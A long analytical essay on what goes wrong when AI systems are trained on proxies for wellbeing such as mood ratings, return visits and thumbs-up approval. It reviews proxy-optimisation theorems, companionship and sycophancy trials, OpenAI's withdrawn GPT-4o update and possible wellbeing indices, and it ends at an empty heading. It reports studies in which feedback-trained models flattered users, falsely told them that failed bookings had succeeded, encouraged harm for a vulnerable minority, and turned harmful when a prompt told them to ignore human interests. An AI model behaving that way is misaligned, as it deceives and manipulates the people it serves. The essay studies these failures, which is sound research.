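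A hedonist would reject the formula, because hedonism values relationships and ability only for the pleasure they bring. The model shows what people would lose if hedonism is false, but it isn't evidence that hedonism is false. The loss also depends on how much the other goods matter. If relationships and ability each counted a tenth as much as mood, the best split would be worth 3.19 and mood alone 3.16, a loss of 1%. Rowland's pleasure-weighted non-hedonists might hold a view like this.

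The model also treats the three goods as competing, though in life they often help each other. Suppose that a unit of effort put into friendships also lifts mood as much as 1.2 units put into mood directly. A system scored on mood would then put everything into friendships, for a mood score of 3.5 and a true value of 6.6. Now suppose the system gets better at producing good feeling directly, so that each unit used that way counts as 1.3. It moves all its effort back to mood. The mood score rises slightly to 3.6, but the true value also falls to 3.6 because nothing goes into friendships. Good feeling is a decent guide to the rest of a life as long as improving that life is the most efficient way to produce it, but engineered pleasure is more efficient.

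### Objectives that leave something out

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) proved a more general result. In their model, people care about several attributes of the world, but the developers give the system an objective that covers only some of them, and the system maximises that objective. More of any attribute is always better, but resources are limited, so past some point the system can raise one attribute only by lowering another.

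If the world settles into a final state under these assumptions, every attribute missing from the objective ends up at its minimum. If a missing attribute were still above its minimum, the system could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise something in its objective, so the state would not be final.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell point out that this outcome may not even be bad. Their second theorem gives two conditions under which the loss can be arbitrarily large. The first is, loosely, that changing the world too far in any direction is either impossible or undesirable, which diminishing returns can help to ensure. The second is that at least one attribute missing from the measure can fall low enough to cause such a loss. The effort model does not meet the second condition, because the system can't spend less than nothing on friendships, so the loss stops at 3.2. But real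 relationships can become worse than having none. For example, an assistant that took a woman's side in every quarrel might leave her with a family that no longer speaks to her.

The paper's example is a system that recommends content. The designer cares about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the wellbeing of the community, but includes only the first two in the objective because the others are harder to measure. Overall value rises at first, levels off and then falls below where it started. The same thing happens whichever two attributes the designer picks.

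In 1991, the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed that employees with several tasks shift their effort from those that are hard to measure to those that are easy to measure. A teacher whose pay depends on test scores, for example, has less reason to spend an afternoon on a pupil's odd question. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) applies this result to AI.

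Later work has concentrated on when the harm begins and how bad it gets. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proves that, under fairly general conditions, optimising a stand-in measure harder either moves the true value in one direction throughout or makes it change direction once. The effort model has such a turning point, at 3.33 units. But a developer can know that a turning point exists without knowing where it is, and the score doesn't show it.

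Researchers call a measure "hackable" if it can rank a worse way of behaving above a better one, but *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that a hackable measure may still lead to good results. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, agree that most known cases have been harmless, but they worry about much more capable systems. They compare an untrained robot, which falls over and does no harm, with a superintelligent one that pursues an arbitrary goal and rearranges the world to suit it. Under the conditions they assume, a sufficiently capable system with a fixed objective about outcomes tends towards catastrophe, because describing what people want precisely enough to prevent this would take an impractical amount of information. The same system does valuable work if its capability is limited to the right level.

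### Four weeks with a friendlier model

Developers can score a system on proxies for mood: what people report feeling, how often they come back, or whether they approve of an answer when they read it. The best evidence on the first two comes from a trial of AI companionship.

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) trained a "steering vector" for Llama-3.1-70B, an open language model. The vector is a set of numbers that they could add to the model's internal activity to change its manner. Adding it made the model joke, describe feelings and experiences as its own, and show interest in the user's life. Subtracting it made the model cold and formal.

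They recruited 2,028 UK adults, matched to the census on age, gender and race, and randomly assigned each to a model with one of five settings, from coldest to warmest. Participants talked to their model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Half discussed their feelings and personal lives, and the rest debated UK policy. About nine in ten finished.

After each conversation, participants rated the model from 0 to 100 on how engaging, likeable and helpful it was. The table compares the two warm settings with the two cold ones.

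| Outcome | Warm models minus cold models |
|---|---|
| Engaging, first session | +11 points |
| Engaging, twentieth session | +4 points |
| Helpful, whole month | +0.2 points (not significant) |
| Sad that the week's conversations are over | +6.0 points |
| Feeling understood | +10.3 points |
| Expecting to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 points |
| Emotional health after a month | 0.00 standard deviations |
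| Social health after a month | +0.04 standard deviations (not significant) |

The warm model's lead in engagement shrank because people with a warm model found it slightly less engaging each day, while people with a cold one found it slightly more engaging. Companies usually collect preferences from single conversations, when a warm model is most appealing, so their data will tend to overstate how much people keep liking it.

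Meanwhile, sadness at parting rose by about 2 points a week across all the settings, and faster in the warmer ones. Most of the rise came in the last week, when participants were about to lose their daily conversations. Participants also felt less understood as the weeks went by, and this decline was steeper with the warmer models. This makes their growing attachment more concerning than it would be in a friendship between people, where excitement often fades as a good relationship deepens.

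Appeal and attachment both peaked at the moderately warm setting and fell at the warmest. Kirk and colleagues also tested 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that newer ones were more relationship-seeking. The typical 2025 model lay between neutral and the setting people found most appealing.

The team measured health with standard questionnaires on depression and anxiety, general wellbeing, loneliness and social connectedness, given before and after the month. They combined the answers into one score for emotional health and one for social health. For emotional health, the margin of error on the difference between warm and cold models ran from −0.05 to 0.05 standard deviations, so any effect over the four weeks, in either direction, was probably tiny.

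That comparison is between two kinds of AI, so it doesn't show whether either was better than no AI. To examine that, the team used a second trial, in which 1,506 people had one session and returned about a month later. Compared with people in the second trial, those who had debated policy every weekday ended the month with slightly better emotional health, by 0.09 standard deviations, while those who had talked about their feelings did not differ. Since the team did not assign people to the two trials at random, the difference may have another cause. The comparison within the main trial is more reliable. In that trial, people who talked about their feelings ended up 0.06 standard deviations worse off than people who debated policy, which is a very small effect.

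### Reported feeling and repeated use

A developer might ask users to rate how they feel after each conversation and train the model to raise those ratings. In Kirk's trial, participants who discussed their feelings gave such ratings, and warm models lifted their mood by about 2.5 points more than cold ones. That difference shrank over the month, and there was no matching difference in their emotional health. A model trained on these ratings would therefore become warmer without making people emotionally healthier.

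A hedonist could fairly count a 2.5-point improvement in mood as a small benefit, even if it soon passes. But the report covers only the few minutes around a conversation, and the other hours of the day matter just as much to a hedonist.

Repeated use fails as a measure of wellbeing in a different way, because people can want something more without liking it more. Kirk and colleagues looked for this pattern in each participant, treating sadness at parting from the model as a sign of wanting, and ratings of how likeable and engaging it was as a sign of liking. For 23% of participants, wanting rose while liking fell. They estimate that one more person will show this pattern for every 23 who use a warm model instead of a cold one, or for every 11 who confide in a warm model instead of debating policy with a cold one.

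These figures need some caution because the classification counts any rise or fall, however small, and sadness rose partly because the study was ending. That sadness is also not quite the same as the urge Berridge measured in rats, since someone may be sad to finish a novel and feel no urge to reread it. The researchers also paid participants to turn up, so the trial cannot show who would have come back unpaid.

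It did let participants choose at the end between leaving at once and spending a little extra time saying goodbye to the model, and 44% said goodbye. Overall, they were no more likely to say goodbye to warm models than to cold ones. People with warm models were more inclined to seek AI companionship in future, which a company that counted return visits would probably see as success, although a month of companionship had not improved their health. This is better evidence against treating repeated use as a proxy for wellbeing.

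The trial has other limits. Four weeks may be too short for a friendship, or the lack of one, to affect someone's health. The participants came from the general population, so the results provide little evidence about people in crisis. The steering vector also changed the model's sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users or agree with them too readily. The model scored 37% on a sycophancy test at a setting colder than any in the trial, and 89% at one warmer than any in the trial. Some of what participants liked may therefore have been the model's agreement with them.

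### Approval in the moment

The main weakness of the third proxy, whether someone approves of an answer when they read it, is that an answer can win approval by agreeing with them. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, first checked how common such agreement is in AI models. They used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong, and chose only posts where the community had decided that the writer was in the wrong. On average, the 11 AI models told the writer they were not at fault in 51% of cases.

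They then ran two experiments. In one, 804 people imagined themselves in such a quarrel and read an AI answer that either took their side or agreed with the community. In the other, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a model that the researchers had set up to be either sycophantic or not. The sycophantic answers made people more certain that they were right, by about 2 points on a seven-point scale in the imagined quarrels and 1 point in the real ones. People also became less willing to apologise or put things right, by 1.5 and 0.5 points respectively.

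But in both experiments, participants rated the sycophantic answers about 9% higher, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again. A company that trained its model on those ratings would be training it to give answers that make conflicts harder to resolve.

Participants may not have done what they said they would, and an apology is not always the right outcome. Someone whose partner treats her badly may need to hear that she has done nothing wrong. The researchers had only the participants' side of the real quarrels, whereas there was a consensus that the person in the imagined quarrels was at fault. But Cheng and colleagues have since found the same result with more people. In the version that *Science* published in March 2026, they report three experiments with 2,405 participants, in which even one conversation made people less willing to take responsibility.

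### The update that OpenAI withdrew

A similar problem reached the public in 2025. On 25 April OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then one of the models behind its assistant ChatGPT, which 500 million people were using each week. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later.

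OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened. The company trains its models on several reward signals at once, which measure whether answers are correct, helpful, safe, consistent with its written rules, and liked by users. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. This was reasonable, since a thumbs-down usually means that something has gone wrong. But OpenAI believes that the update's changes together weakened the main signal that had been limiting sycophancy.

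Before the release, OpenAI's automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process, so it had to weigh the users' approval against the testers' unease. It gave more weight to the users' approval and released the new version, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

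In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would instead give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. That should help with answers that people later regret, but it would help less with the deceived businessman, because he stays satisfied for life.

OpenAI's explanation is an early assessment by the company responsible, which did not publish an experiment that removed only the thumbs signal. The account of the release decision is more reliable. OpenAI had two proxies for whether the model was good for people, but both measured approval, so the second could not correct the first.

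### How training turns approval into agreement

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when this kind of training makes a model more sycophantic. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, starts with people comparing pairs of answers. Developers train a "reward model" to predict which answer people will prefer, then train the assistant to produce answers that score well, with a penalty for straying too far from how it behaved before. In the ideal case,

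new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × e^(βr)

where r is the answer's reward and β is the strength of the training.

In an invented example, a user states something false, and the untrained assistant agrees 20% of the time. People slightly prefer agreement, so every answer that agrees scores one point more than every answer that corrects the user. Training quickly raises the rate of agreement, to 40% at β = 1, about 65% at β = 2 and about 83% at β = 3. The same training would make agreement rarer if correcting answers scored the extra point, and it would have no agreement to amplify if the assistant never agreed to begin with.

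So the outcome depends on which kind of answer the reward model scores higher. Shapira and colleagues took factual questions, added a user's mistaken belief, and generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each. On roughly 30–40% of the questions, publicly available reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score. The team then had a model write several answers and kept the one with the highest reward. Choosing from more answers increased sycophancy on the questions where agreeing answers had scored higher on average, and reduced it on the rest.

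This result is more encouraging than the title suggests, since on most questions the pressure was towards the truth. But a developer still can't fix sycophancy by training harder on the same scores. The questions were also factual, so a rater could in principle look up the answers. Raters may reward sympathy more often when they can't do that, as when judging whether a stranger was right to stop speaking to her sister. The mathematics assumes unlimited data and perfect training, which no company has.

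Users' feedback may be harder to learn from safely than paid raters' comparisons. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, took a small model that had already had safety training and trained it on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, the model's tool for booking flights failed. Users disliked hearing about errors and could not see the tool, so the model learned to tell them that the booking had gone through. In another, users wanted encouragement for drug use, violence or theft, and the model learned to give it.

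The researchers then made only some of the users reward harmful encouragement. Even when these users were 2% of the total, the model learned to recognise them from what they revealed about themselves, and behaved normally with everyone else. Average satisfaction would then look excellent, and a tester posing as an ordinary user would find nothing wrong. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity also often missed the change in the model's behaviour.

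Language models played all the users in this study, and Williams and colleagues say that one of their settings was unrealistic. The experiments show that a model can learn in training to identify and exploit a vulnerable minority of users if those users' ratings reward that behaviour, but they don't measure how many real people give such ratings.

### From pleasure electrodes to language models

Writers on AI worried about this long before anyone trained a chatbot on users' thumbs-up ratings. In *Value Is Fragile* (2009), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that human values have many parts and that losing even one could ruin the future. For instance, a system without our dislike of boredom might settle on a single best experience and replay it for ever. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined a very capable machine that is given the goal of making people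 happy and pursues it by putting electrodes in the pleasure centres of their brains.

Both imagined a system that pursues one goal to the limit. Many people think this poorly describes today's language models, which learn from an enormous amount of human writing, including novels about lonely people and arguments about Nozick's machine. A model trained on this writing learns something about why friends matter, without anyone having to write it as a formula. Training also uses several signals, as OpenAI's does, and developers change them when something goes wrong. The proofs about fixed objectives and unlimited optimisation would then have little relevance to these systems.

 

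The objection is probably right about what the models have learned, but a model that has learned what is good for people isn't necessarily trained to produce it. GPT-4o, for example, could presumably have explained the dangers of flattery while it was flattering people. However many signals a developer uses, training has to combine them to determine which answers to make more likely, and changing how much each one counts can shift the result, as OpenAI found. This can happen even if the model does not have a high score as its goal. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) grants that a simple score can sometimes rank answers perfectly, but points out that when it doesn't, keeping the high-scoring answers can be enough to make the score's mistakes common.

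Developers can change the objective, which is a stronger point in their favour. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's worst results depend on nobody revising it, and OpenAI revised its own within days. It could do so because the flattery was obvious and many people found it unpleasant. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that high scores go with real quality early in training but mainly with superficial features later. A model partway through this shift, slightly too agreeable and slightly too good at keeping people company, would give users little to complain about.

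In the effort model, such a system might put six units of effort into mood. The value of the woman's life would be 5.3 instead of 5.5, but she would be in a better mood than before. Neither she nor the developers would have much reason to object, and the next improvement in the score would reduce the value of her life by more than the last one did.

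## Candidate wellbeing targets tested on the same cases

A system that produces slightly too much good feeling will draw few complaints, so developers can't rely on complaints to correct it and need a better target from the start. The five obvious candidates are how people feel from moment to moment, how satisfied they are with their lives, whether they get what they choose, whether they get what they would want if they were well informed, and an index of several goods. All five sound reasonable in general, and their differences become clear only when we apply them to the same people.

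### Five people and their alternatives

- A woman with a decent, ordinary life could move permanently into a perfect simulation. She would enjoy it more than her present life and believe it was real. Like most people who hear this offer, she refuses.
- A man could take a daily pill that makes nearly all his experiences pleasant, without affecting his health, job, family or abilities.
- A patient spends most of the day pressing a button that stimulates her brain. It now gives her less pleasure than the family life it has displaced, and she wishes she could stop.
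- A cheerful man's wife, children and colleagues only pretend to care about him, and he will never find out.
- A patient in severe pain asks for a treatment that would relieve it without side effects.

The table shows whether each person would score better or worse than in the alternative. It assumes perfect measurement, which no real system has.

| Case and alternative | Momentary feeling | Life satisfaction | Satisfied choices | Informed preferences | Index of several goods |
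|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated life or real life | Better | Better | Worse before entry, better after | Worse for most people | Worse, if reality has enough weight |
| Mood pill or no pill | Better | Probably better | Varies | Varies | Better |
| Pressing the button or stopping | Worse | Worse | Better | Worse | Worse |
| Deceived or truly loved | Same | Same | Same | Worse | Worse |
| Pain relief or continued pain | Better | Better | Better | Better | Better |

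All five targets support treating the patient's pain, so a developer does not need a theory of wellbeing to get that case right. The verdict on the button depends on how much the patient enjoys it. Portenoy's patient may have enjoyed her stimulator far more. With enough pleasure, the button would score better on momentary feeling too.

### Feeling and satisfaction

The best-established survey questions come from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries. The OECD's *Core and extended survey modules* (2025) includes questions on how much of yesterday people felt happy, worried, calm or sad, on a scale from 0 to 10. The OECD recommends them only for surveys of at least 2,000 people, because any one person's yesterday may have been unusual. An assistant with one user would have to ask the questions much more often.

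A system that maximised momentary feeling would look for the easiest source of it, such as the pill or the simulation. Some human evidence supports this target. When people judged how well a cheerful but despised man was doing, they gave more weight to his state of mind than to his circumstances. But most people refuse the simulation, and nearly half refuse the pill.

Good lives also contain painful hours. *Position* (Anderson, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) gives the examples of a woman in labour, who may be in great pain yet extremely happy, and an athlete who is uncomfortable but proud of a personal record. A system that scored each hour by how pleasant it was might discourage the athlete from training. Hedonists can avoid this by adding up feeling over a whole life, as their theory requires, but the system would then have to predict years of feeling from a few conversations.

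Life satisfaction is the measure governments use most. The OECD words the question as "Overall, how satisfied are you with life as a whole these days?" and advises statistical offices that can include only one question to use this one. By 2023, close to 90% of OECD countries collected life satisfaction data, according to the OECD's *Measuring subjective well-being* (2025).

Because people judge their lives against a standard, a strong optimiser could raise their satisfaction by lowering their expectations. It could also get higher ratings by choosing when to ask. The OECD tells survey designers to put the life satisfaction question near the start and to avoid placing it straight after questions about health or money, which may influence the answer. An assistant could strongly influence the answer by spending half an hour reminding its user of what went well that week before asking.

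People also adapt to illness and disability, so a system that aimed only at satisfaction would have little reason to cure someone who had become happy again. In surveys by Adler and colleagues, participants often chose health over happiness, which suggests that many people would still want the cure.

### Choices and informed preferences

Companies already optimise something close to satisfied choices when they record what users click on, buy and come back to. In *Machine Love*, Lehman (2023) argues that these records become unreliable as designers get better at making "super-stimuli", which attract people more strongly than anything in the environment where human instincts evolved.

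Lehman illustrates the problem with a simulated person who moves around a grid looking for squares that meet its needs, from shelter up to self-fulfilment. It works on its most basic unmet need and returns to the most attractive square it knows for that need. This meets its needs well as long as the most attractive squares are also the most satisfying. Lehman then adds squares for belonging that are more attractive but satisfy the need more slowly. The simulated person prefers these and has to stay on them longer, so it has less time for its higher needs. A company that measured only time spent on a square would count the longer stays as an improvement.

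The model illustrates an assumption and provides no evidence about people. But some people behave similarly, such as the cocaine users who kept choosing a button they called worthless. Choices are a better guide to wellbeing in ordinary conditions, where people mostly choose what they expect to make them happier.

The simulated life shows another weakness of this target. The woman's refusal to enter the machine counts against putting her in it. Once inside, though, she would seem to get everything she chose and would never try to leave, so a system that counted only her later behaviour would have a reason to get her in despite her refusal.

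A target based on informed preferences avoids this mistake because it depends on what she would want for herself if she knew the facts and thought about them calmly. It also gives sensible results for the deceived man, who presumably wants real love, and for the patient who wishes she could stop pressing the button. It allows for the minority who would enter the machine knowing fully what it is.

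Nobody can observe what a fully informed person would want. Anderson and colleagues propose training assistants partly on delayed outcomes, such as whether people regret a decision or have made progress towards their goals. This should discourage advice that feels good briefly but causes longer-lasting trouble. But neither the woman in the simulation nor the deceived man would report regret, because they would never learn the truth. A system that minimised reported regret could therefore succeed by hiding bad outcomes as well as by preventing them.

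Delayed feedback is also hard to learn from. If a woman makes up with her sister two months after a conversation with an assistant, the advice may have helped, or the sister may have calmed down on her own. Anderson and colleagues warn that training tends to drift back towards immediate, plentiful signals.

Even carefully informing people can change what they say they want. Acceptance of Nozick's machine was higher among people who read Weijers's fuller description of it, and an advertising slogan overcame people's reluctance to change fundamental traits with a drug. A strong optimiser could search for the accurate description that leads people to state the preference it can most easily satisfy.

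### Adding goods or multiplying them

An index uses a separate measure for each good, so it can register what the deceived man lacks even if he never notices. Its designer still has to combine the measures. Suppose a system can divide ten units between a person's mood, m, and contact with reality, c, with weights of 0.6 and 0.4. The simplest method is a weighted sum:

S = 0.6m + 0.4c

Each unit put into mood adds 0.6, and each unit put into contact with reality adds 0.4. These amounts stay the same however good the person's mood already is, so the system puts all ten units into mood and none into contact, even though the designer gave contact two-fifths of the weight.

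A weighted geometric mean multiplies the goods instead:

G = m^0.6 × c^0.4

Now an extra unit of either good adds more when the person has little of it. The best split is where one more unit of either would add the same amount, which happens when 0.6/m = 0.4/c. If there are ten units to divide, six go to mood and four to contact.

| Mood | Contact | Weighted sum | Weighted geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|
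| 10 | 0 | 6.0 | 0 |
| 9 | 1 | 5.8 | 3.7 |
| 8 | 2 | 5.6 | 4.6 |
| 6 | 4 | 5.2 | 5.1 |
| 5 | 5 | 5.0 | 5.0 |

The geometric mean prevents the system from abandoning contact, but it gives a perfectly contented person with no contact a score of zero, the same as someone with neither contentment nor contact. Few people seem to agree with that score. More than half of Weijers's students thought Boris should choose the more enjoyable life in the machine, which would make no sense if that life were worth nothing to him.

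This problem is more serious for people in pain. A patient with advanced dementia may have lost all contact with reality and still be in severe pain. If treatment raises her mood from 1 to 6, her geometric mean stays at zero because her score for contact with reality is zero. A system using this index would have no reason to treat her, although all five targets in the first table support pain relief.

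The score of zero also depends on where the scale starts. If the designer labels the same levels from 1 to 11 instead of 0 to 10, the contented person with no contact scores 11^0.6 × 1^0.4, or about 4.2. A geometric mean therefore needs a scale on which zero means none of the good, and a survey answer of "not at all satisfied" may not mean that.

A third method is to add the goods but give each one diminishing returns, as in the earlier model of effort. With the formula 0.6√m + 0.4√c, the system puts about 6.9 units into mood and 3.1 into contact. The contented person with no contact gets 83% of the best possible score. This method avoids both the all-mood result and the zero score, though someone who thinks reality matters a lot may find 83% too high.

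### Minimum levels

A designer can also set a minimum for each good and penalize scores below it. Suppose we keep the weighted sum but subtract an extra point for each unit that mood or contact falls below 3. The next table compares the three methods using invented scores.

| Person | Mood | Contact | Weighted sum | Geometric mean | Sum with minimums |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In an ordinary life | 5 | 5 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
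| The same person on the pill | 9 | 5 | 7.4 | 7.1 | 7.4 |
| The same person in the simulation | 10 | 0 | 6.0 | 0 | 3.0 |
| Dementia patient in pain | 1 | 0 | 0.6 | 0 | −4.4 |
| The same patient after treatment | 6 | 0 | 3.6 | 0 | 0.6 |

With minimums, the simulation scores worse than an ordinary life but still has some value, and treating the dementia patient's pain produces a large gain. The pill still scores well because it leaves contact with reality unchanged. A designer who thinks people should grieve at funerals would have to add fitting emotions to the index.

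Minimums also have a weakness, since the system will only just meet them. If it again has ten units to divide, it will put exactly three into contact and the other seven into mood, because a unit of contact is worth 1.4 points below the minimum but only 0.4 above it. The choice of 3 as the minimum then matters more than the choice of weights, and there is little evidence about where to set it.

Existing surveys offer some possible cut-offs. The OECD recommends reporting how many people score 4 or below on life satisfaction, and it counts pain of 7 or more out of 10 as severe. But statisticians chose these thresholds to describe populations. A system rewarded for reducing the number of people at 4 or below on life satisfaction would have an incentive to move someone from 4 to 5 and neglect someone at 1, who is worse off but harder to raise above 4. Subtracting points for the size of the shortfall,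 as in the example, avoids this.

Another option is to meet the most basic needs first, as Lehman's simulated person does. Lehman does not claim that real people work this way, and a strict order would be hard to defend because someone with an insecure job still needs friends. An assistant that refused to help with friendship until the job was safe would serve that person poorly.

### Can surveys supply the weights?

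*Beyond Happiness and Satisfaction* (2012), by Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues, is the most ambitious attempt to find weights, covering 136 aspects of life. They showed about 4,600 American adults pairs of options that differed in a few aspects, such as happiness or health, and asked which they would choose. They randomly varied the aspects and the size of the differences, which let them estimate how much a small improvement in each aspect was worth.

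Happiness, life satisfaction and health had some of the largest weights, but several aspects of family life, security, freedom of choice, morality and meaning had weights at least as large. This is good evidence against an index based only on mood. It does not directly support giving weight to contact with reality, since people may value security or family partly because these make them feel good.

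Benjamin and colleagues make clear that these weights apply to small changes. For large changes, the index can rank only some pairs of lives. The earlier example shows why this matters for a strong optimiser. If people's true wellbeing follows the geometric mean, then at six units of mood and four of contact, one more unit of either is worth about 0.5, so a survey would find equal weights. At nine and one, another unit of contact is worth six times as much as another unit of mood. If a system kept using the weights from the first survey, nothing in them would stop it from taking contact away. Its developers would have to repeat the survey as people's lives changed.

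People's answers also depend on what they are asked. Adler and colleagues found that people put happiness before health more often when the question described happiness as good mood rather than life satisfaction, and when they were choosing for someone else. When Benjamin and colleagues asked participants to vote on national policies instead of choosing for themselves, participants also gave high weight to political rights and compassion towards the poor.

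Some of this variation is reasonable, because satisfaction and mood differ and a voter has other people to consider. But a developer who needs a single number for happiness must choose which question to ask, and the survey results can't settle that choice. Benjamin and colleagues admit that hypothetical choices are not an unbiased measure of what people really prefer, but they still think people's own answers are a better guide than experts' opinions.

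Survey weights are therefore more useful as a range than as exact values. Disagreement between them doesn't matter if a proposed change improves someone's life under every plausible set of weights. But if the result depends on whether the survey question uses "happy" or "satisfied", the system has no firm basis for acting on its own.

### What current instruments score

In the OECD's core survey, which takes about a minute, people rate from 0 to 10 how satisfied they are with life, how worthwhile their activities feel and how much pain they have been in over the past week. A woman in Nozick's tank and the deceived man could both truthfully answer 10, 10 and 0, the best possible result. The patient in severe pain would score badly on at least the last question, so her treatment would count as an improvement.

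In its guidance, the OECD treats these answers as one part of wellbeing, alongside income, health, knowledge, safety and social connections. It does not assume that the parts of subjective wellbeing can be added up, and its statisticians report them separately. The United Nations Economic Commission for Europe lists ten dimensions of wellbeing, including housing and social connections, according to IISD's *UNECE Issues Guidelines to Measure Well-being Beyond GDP*.

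IEEE 7010, published by the engineering association IEEE in 2020, applies this approach to AI. It recommends that developers consult the people a system may affect, choose indicators for many areas of their lives and keep collecting data after release. The procedure assesses effects on wellbeing but does not produce a single score for a system to maximise. Developers who follow it could notice that an assistant's users feel better but see their friends less, though they would still have to decide what to do about it.

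Benchmarks for AI models score the models' answers rather than wellbeing targets. *Measuring AI Alignment with Human Flourishing* (Hilliard, Jagadeesh and colleagues, 2025) tested 28 models on 1,229 questions about seven areas: character, relationships, happiness, meaning, health, finances and faith. The highest-scoring model, OpenAI's o3, scored 72 out of 100 overall but 43 on faith.

The overall score is the geometric mean of the seven area scores, which is meant to keep strong areas from hiding a weak one. This method lowers the overall score sharply only when an area's score is close to zero. It made little difference for o3, since the ordinary average of its seven scores is 73. If its faith score had been 5, the ordinary average would have been 68 and the geometric mean about 53.

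The choice of areas matters more. Hilliard and colleagues took most of them from the epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele, who considered religious community a route to flourishing, not a main component of it. They added faith as a seventh area, partly because research had linked it to flourishing in other parts of life. A religious user may welcome this addition, but an atheist might reasonably ask why an assistant that scores low on faith should be worse for her.

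The questions also measure something quite different from a good life. About 22% of them are multiple-choice questions on anatomy, medicine and nutrition, so a model can earn marks for health by answering anatomy questions correctly. Hilliard and colleagues acknowledge that researchers would have to follow people over time to find out whether they flourish after taking a model's advice. Each question also gets only one answer, with no further conversation.

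*Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, 2026) combined 809 measures from 26 benchmarks. It used conversations of up to six turns, in which another AI model played a teenager or an adult and pushed the tested model towards a mistake. Across ten models, the tested models showed the desirable behaviour in 68.7% of the relevant tests, but avoided the harmful behaviour in only 53.1%.

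Some of the measures relate closely to the problem of repeated use. Only 1.7% of conversations passed tests of whether the model avoided encouraging the user to continue or resume the conversation. Models also did poorly on supporting learning, because they often did students' work for them. A satisfaction rating would probably miss both problems, since a student with a deadline may be delighted to receive a finished essay.

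ImpactBench also shows how an index can end up with weights that nobody chose. Its main scores count every conversation equally, so benchmarks with more measures have more influence. Just over half of the measures of harm come from two of the 26 benchmarks. When Archiwaranguprok and colleagues gave each benchmark equal weight, GPT-5.6 Luna fell from second to fourth place at avoiding harm, while GPT-5.6 Terra stayed first. They published both results, so readers can see which conclusions depend on the weighting.

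A model that scores well may behave worse when its instructions change. ForkLog reported in November 2025 that 15 models behaved acceptably on another test, HumaneBench, under normal conditions, but 67% of them began to act harmfully after receiving a simple prompt to ignore human interests.

All these tests measure how a model behaves, which is useful because developers can run them before release. They cannot show whether the deceived man has real friends or whether the woman with the button has stopped pressing it. A model trained to maximise its benchmark score could also learn to behave well in six-turn conversations but become possessive by the sixtieth turn of a longer one. *Positive Alignment* (2026) suggests measuring short-term changes in people's sense of autonomy, competence and connection to others, in the hope that these predict how their lives go later. These feelings may predict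 that in ordinary life, but a good simulation would also produce all three.

### Acting without knowing which theory is right

A developer can consider several theories of wellbeing without choosing one. Some of the five cases are easy even if the developer is unsure which theory is right. Hedonists, desire theorists and objective-list theorists can all support relieving the patient's pain. If the deceived man's life would feel the same with a sincere family, that life is no worse for him by the hedonist's standard and better by the other two. The simulation is harder because one theory may count as a loss what another counts as a gain.

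One approach is to weight each theory by how likely it is to be true. Suppose a developer considers two views equally likely. On the first, a life's value equals the units of mood in it. On the second, its value is a weighted geometric mean of mood and contact. If the developer has ten units to divide, the best split is about 8.7 for mood and 1.3 for contact. Contact would get four units if the second view were certain.

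This calculation assumes that one point on the first view is worth the same as one point on the second, and there is no agreed way to check that. If we count each hedonistic point double, contact's share falls to about half a unit. A developer could present the result as a neutral compromise even though it depended largely on the choice of scale.

It may be safer to act confidently only where the theories agree, and to make smaller, reversible changes where they don't. For example, an assistant could readily help someone find treatment for pain but leave a decision about a lifelong mood pill to the person concerned. This approach is slower than maximising an expected score, so people may miss benefits while they wait.

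### What the other goods cost

Hedonists can object that those missed benefits are happiness that someone would have felt. In the ten-unit example, moving from all mood to the six-and-four split takes four units of mood from a person and gives her something whose absence she would never have noticed. If hedonism is true, she has lost 40% of her wellbeing for the sake of a philosophical intuition, and the total loss across millions of users would be enormous.

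The evidence about what people want is a partial reply. Many say they would give up some happiness for health or family, and Rowland's participants preferred reality when pleasure was equal. But people can be wrong about what is good for them, and survey respondents never had to live with the less happy option they chose.

A better reply is that the other goods usually produce happiness too. Friends, skills and accurate beliefs help people cope when something goes wrong, and they are harder to fake than a good rating after a conversation. A hedonist could therefore include them in the index as safeguards against bad measurement. She would want to give them less weight if measurement improved, and would see no reason to keep them if a machine could reliably provide more happiness without them.

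The hedonist and her critics would disagree most about someone who is already fairly happy, because she would put the next unit into mood and they would put it into friendship or knowledge. They would disagree much less about someone in misery. In the example, if the minimum for mood is 3, raising mood from 1 to 2 adds 1.6 points, which is more than a unit of contact adds at any level. A lonely woman with severe depression could be treated for her mood at once, without having to make a friend first.

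## Limits on how an AI system may raise wellbeing

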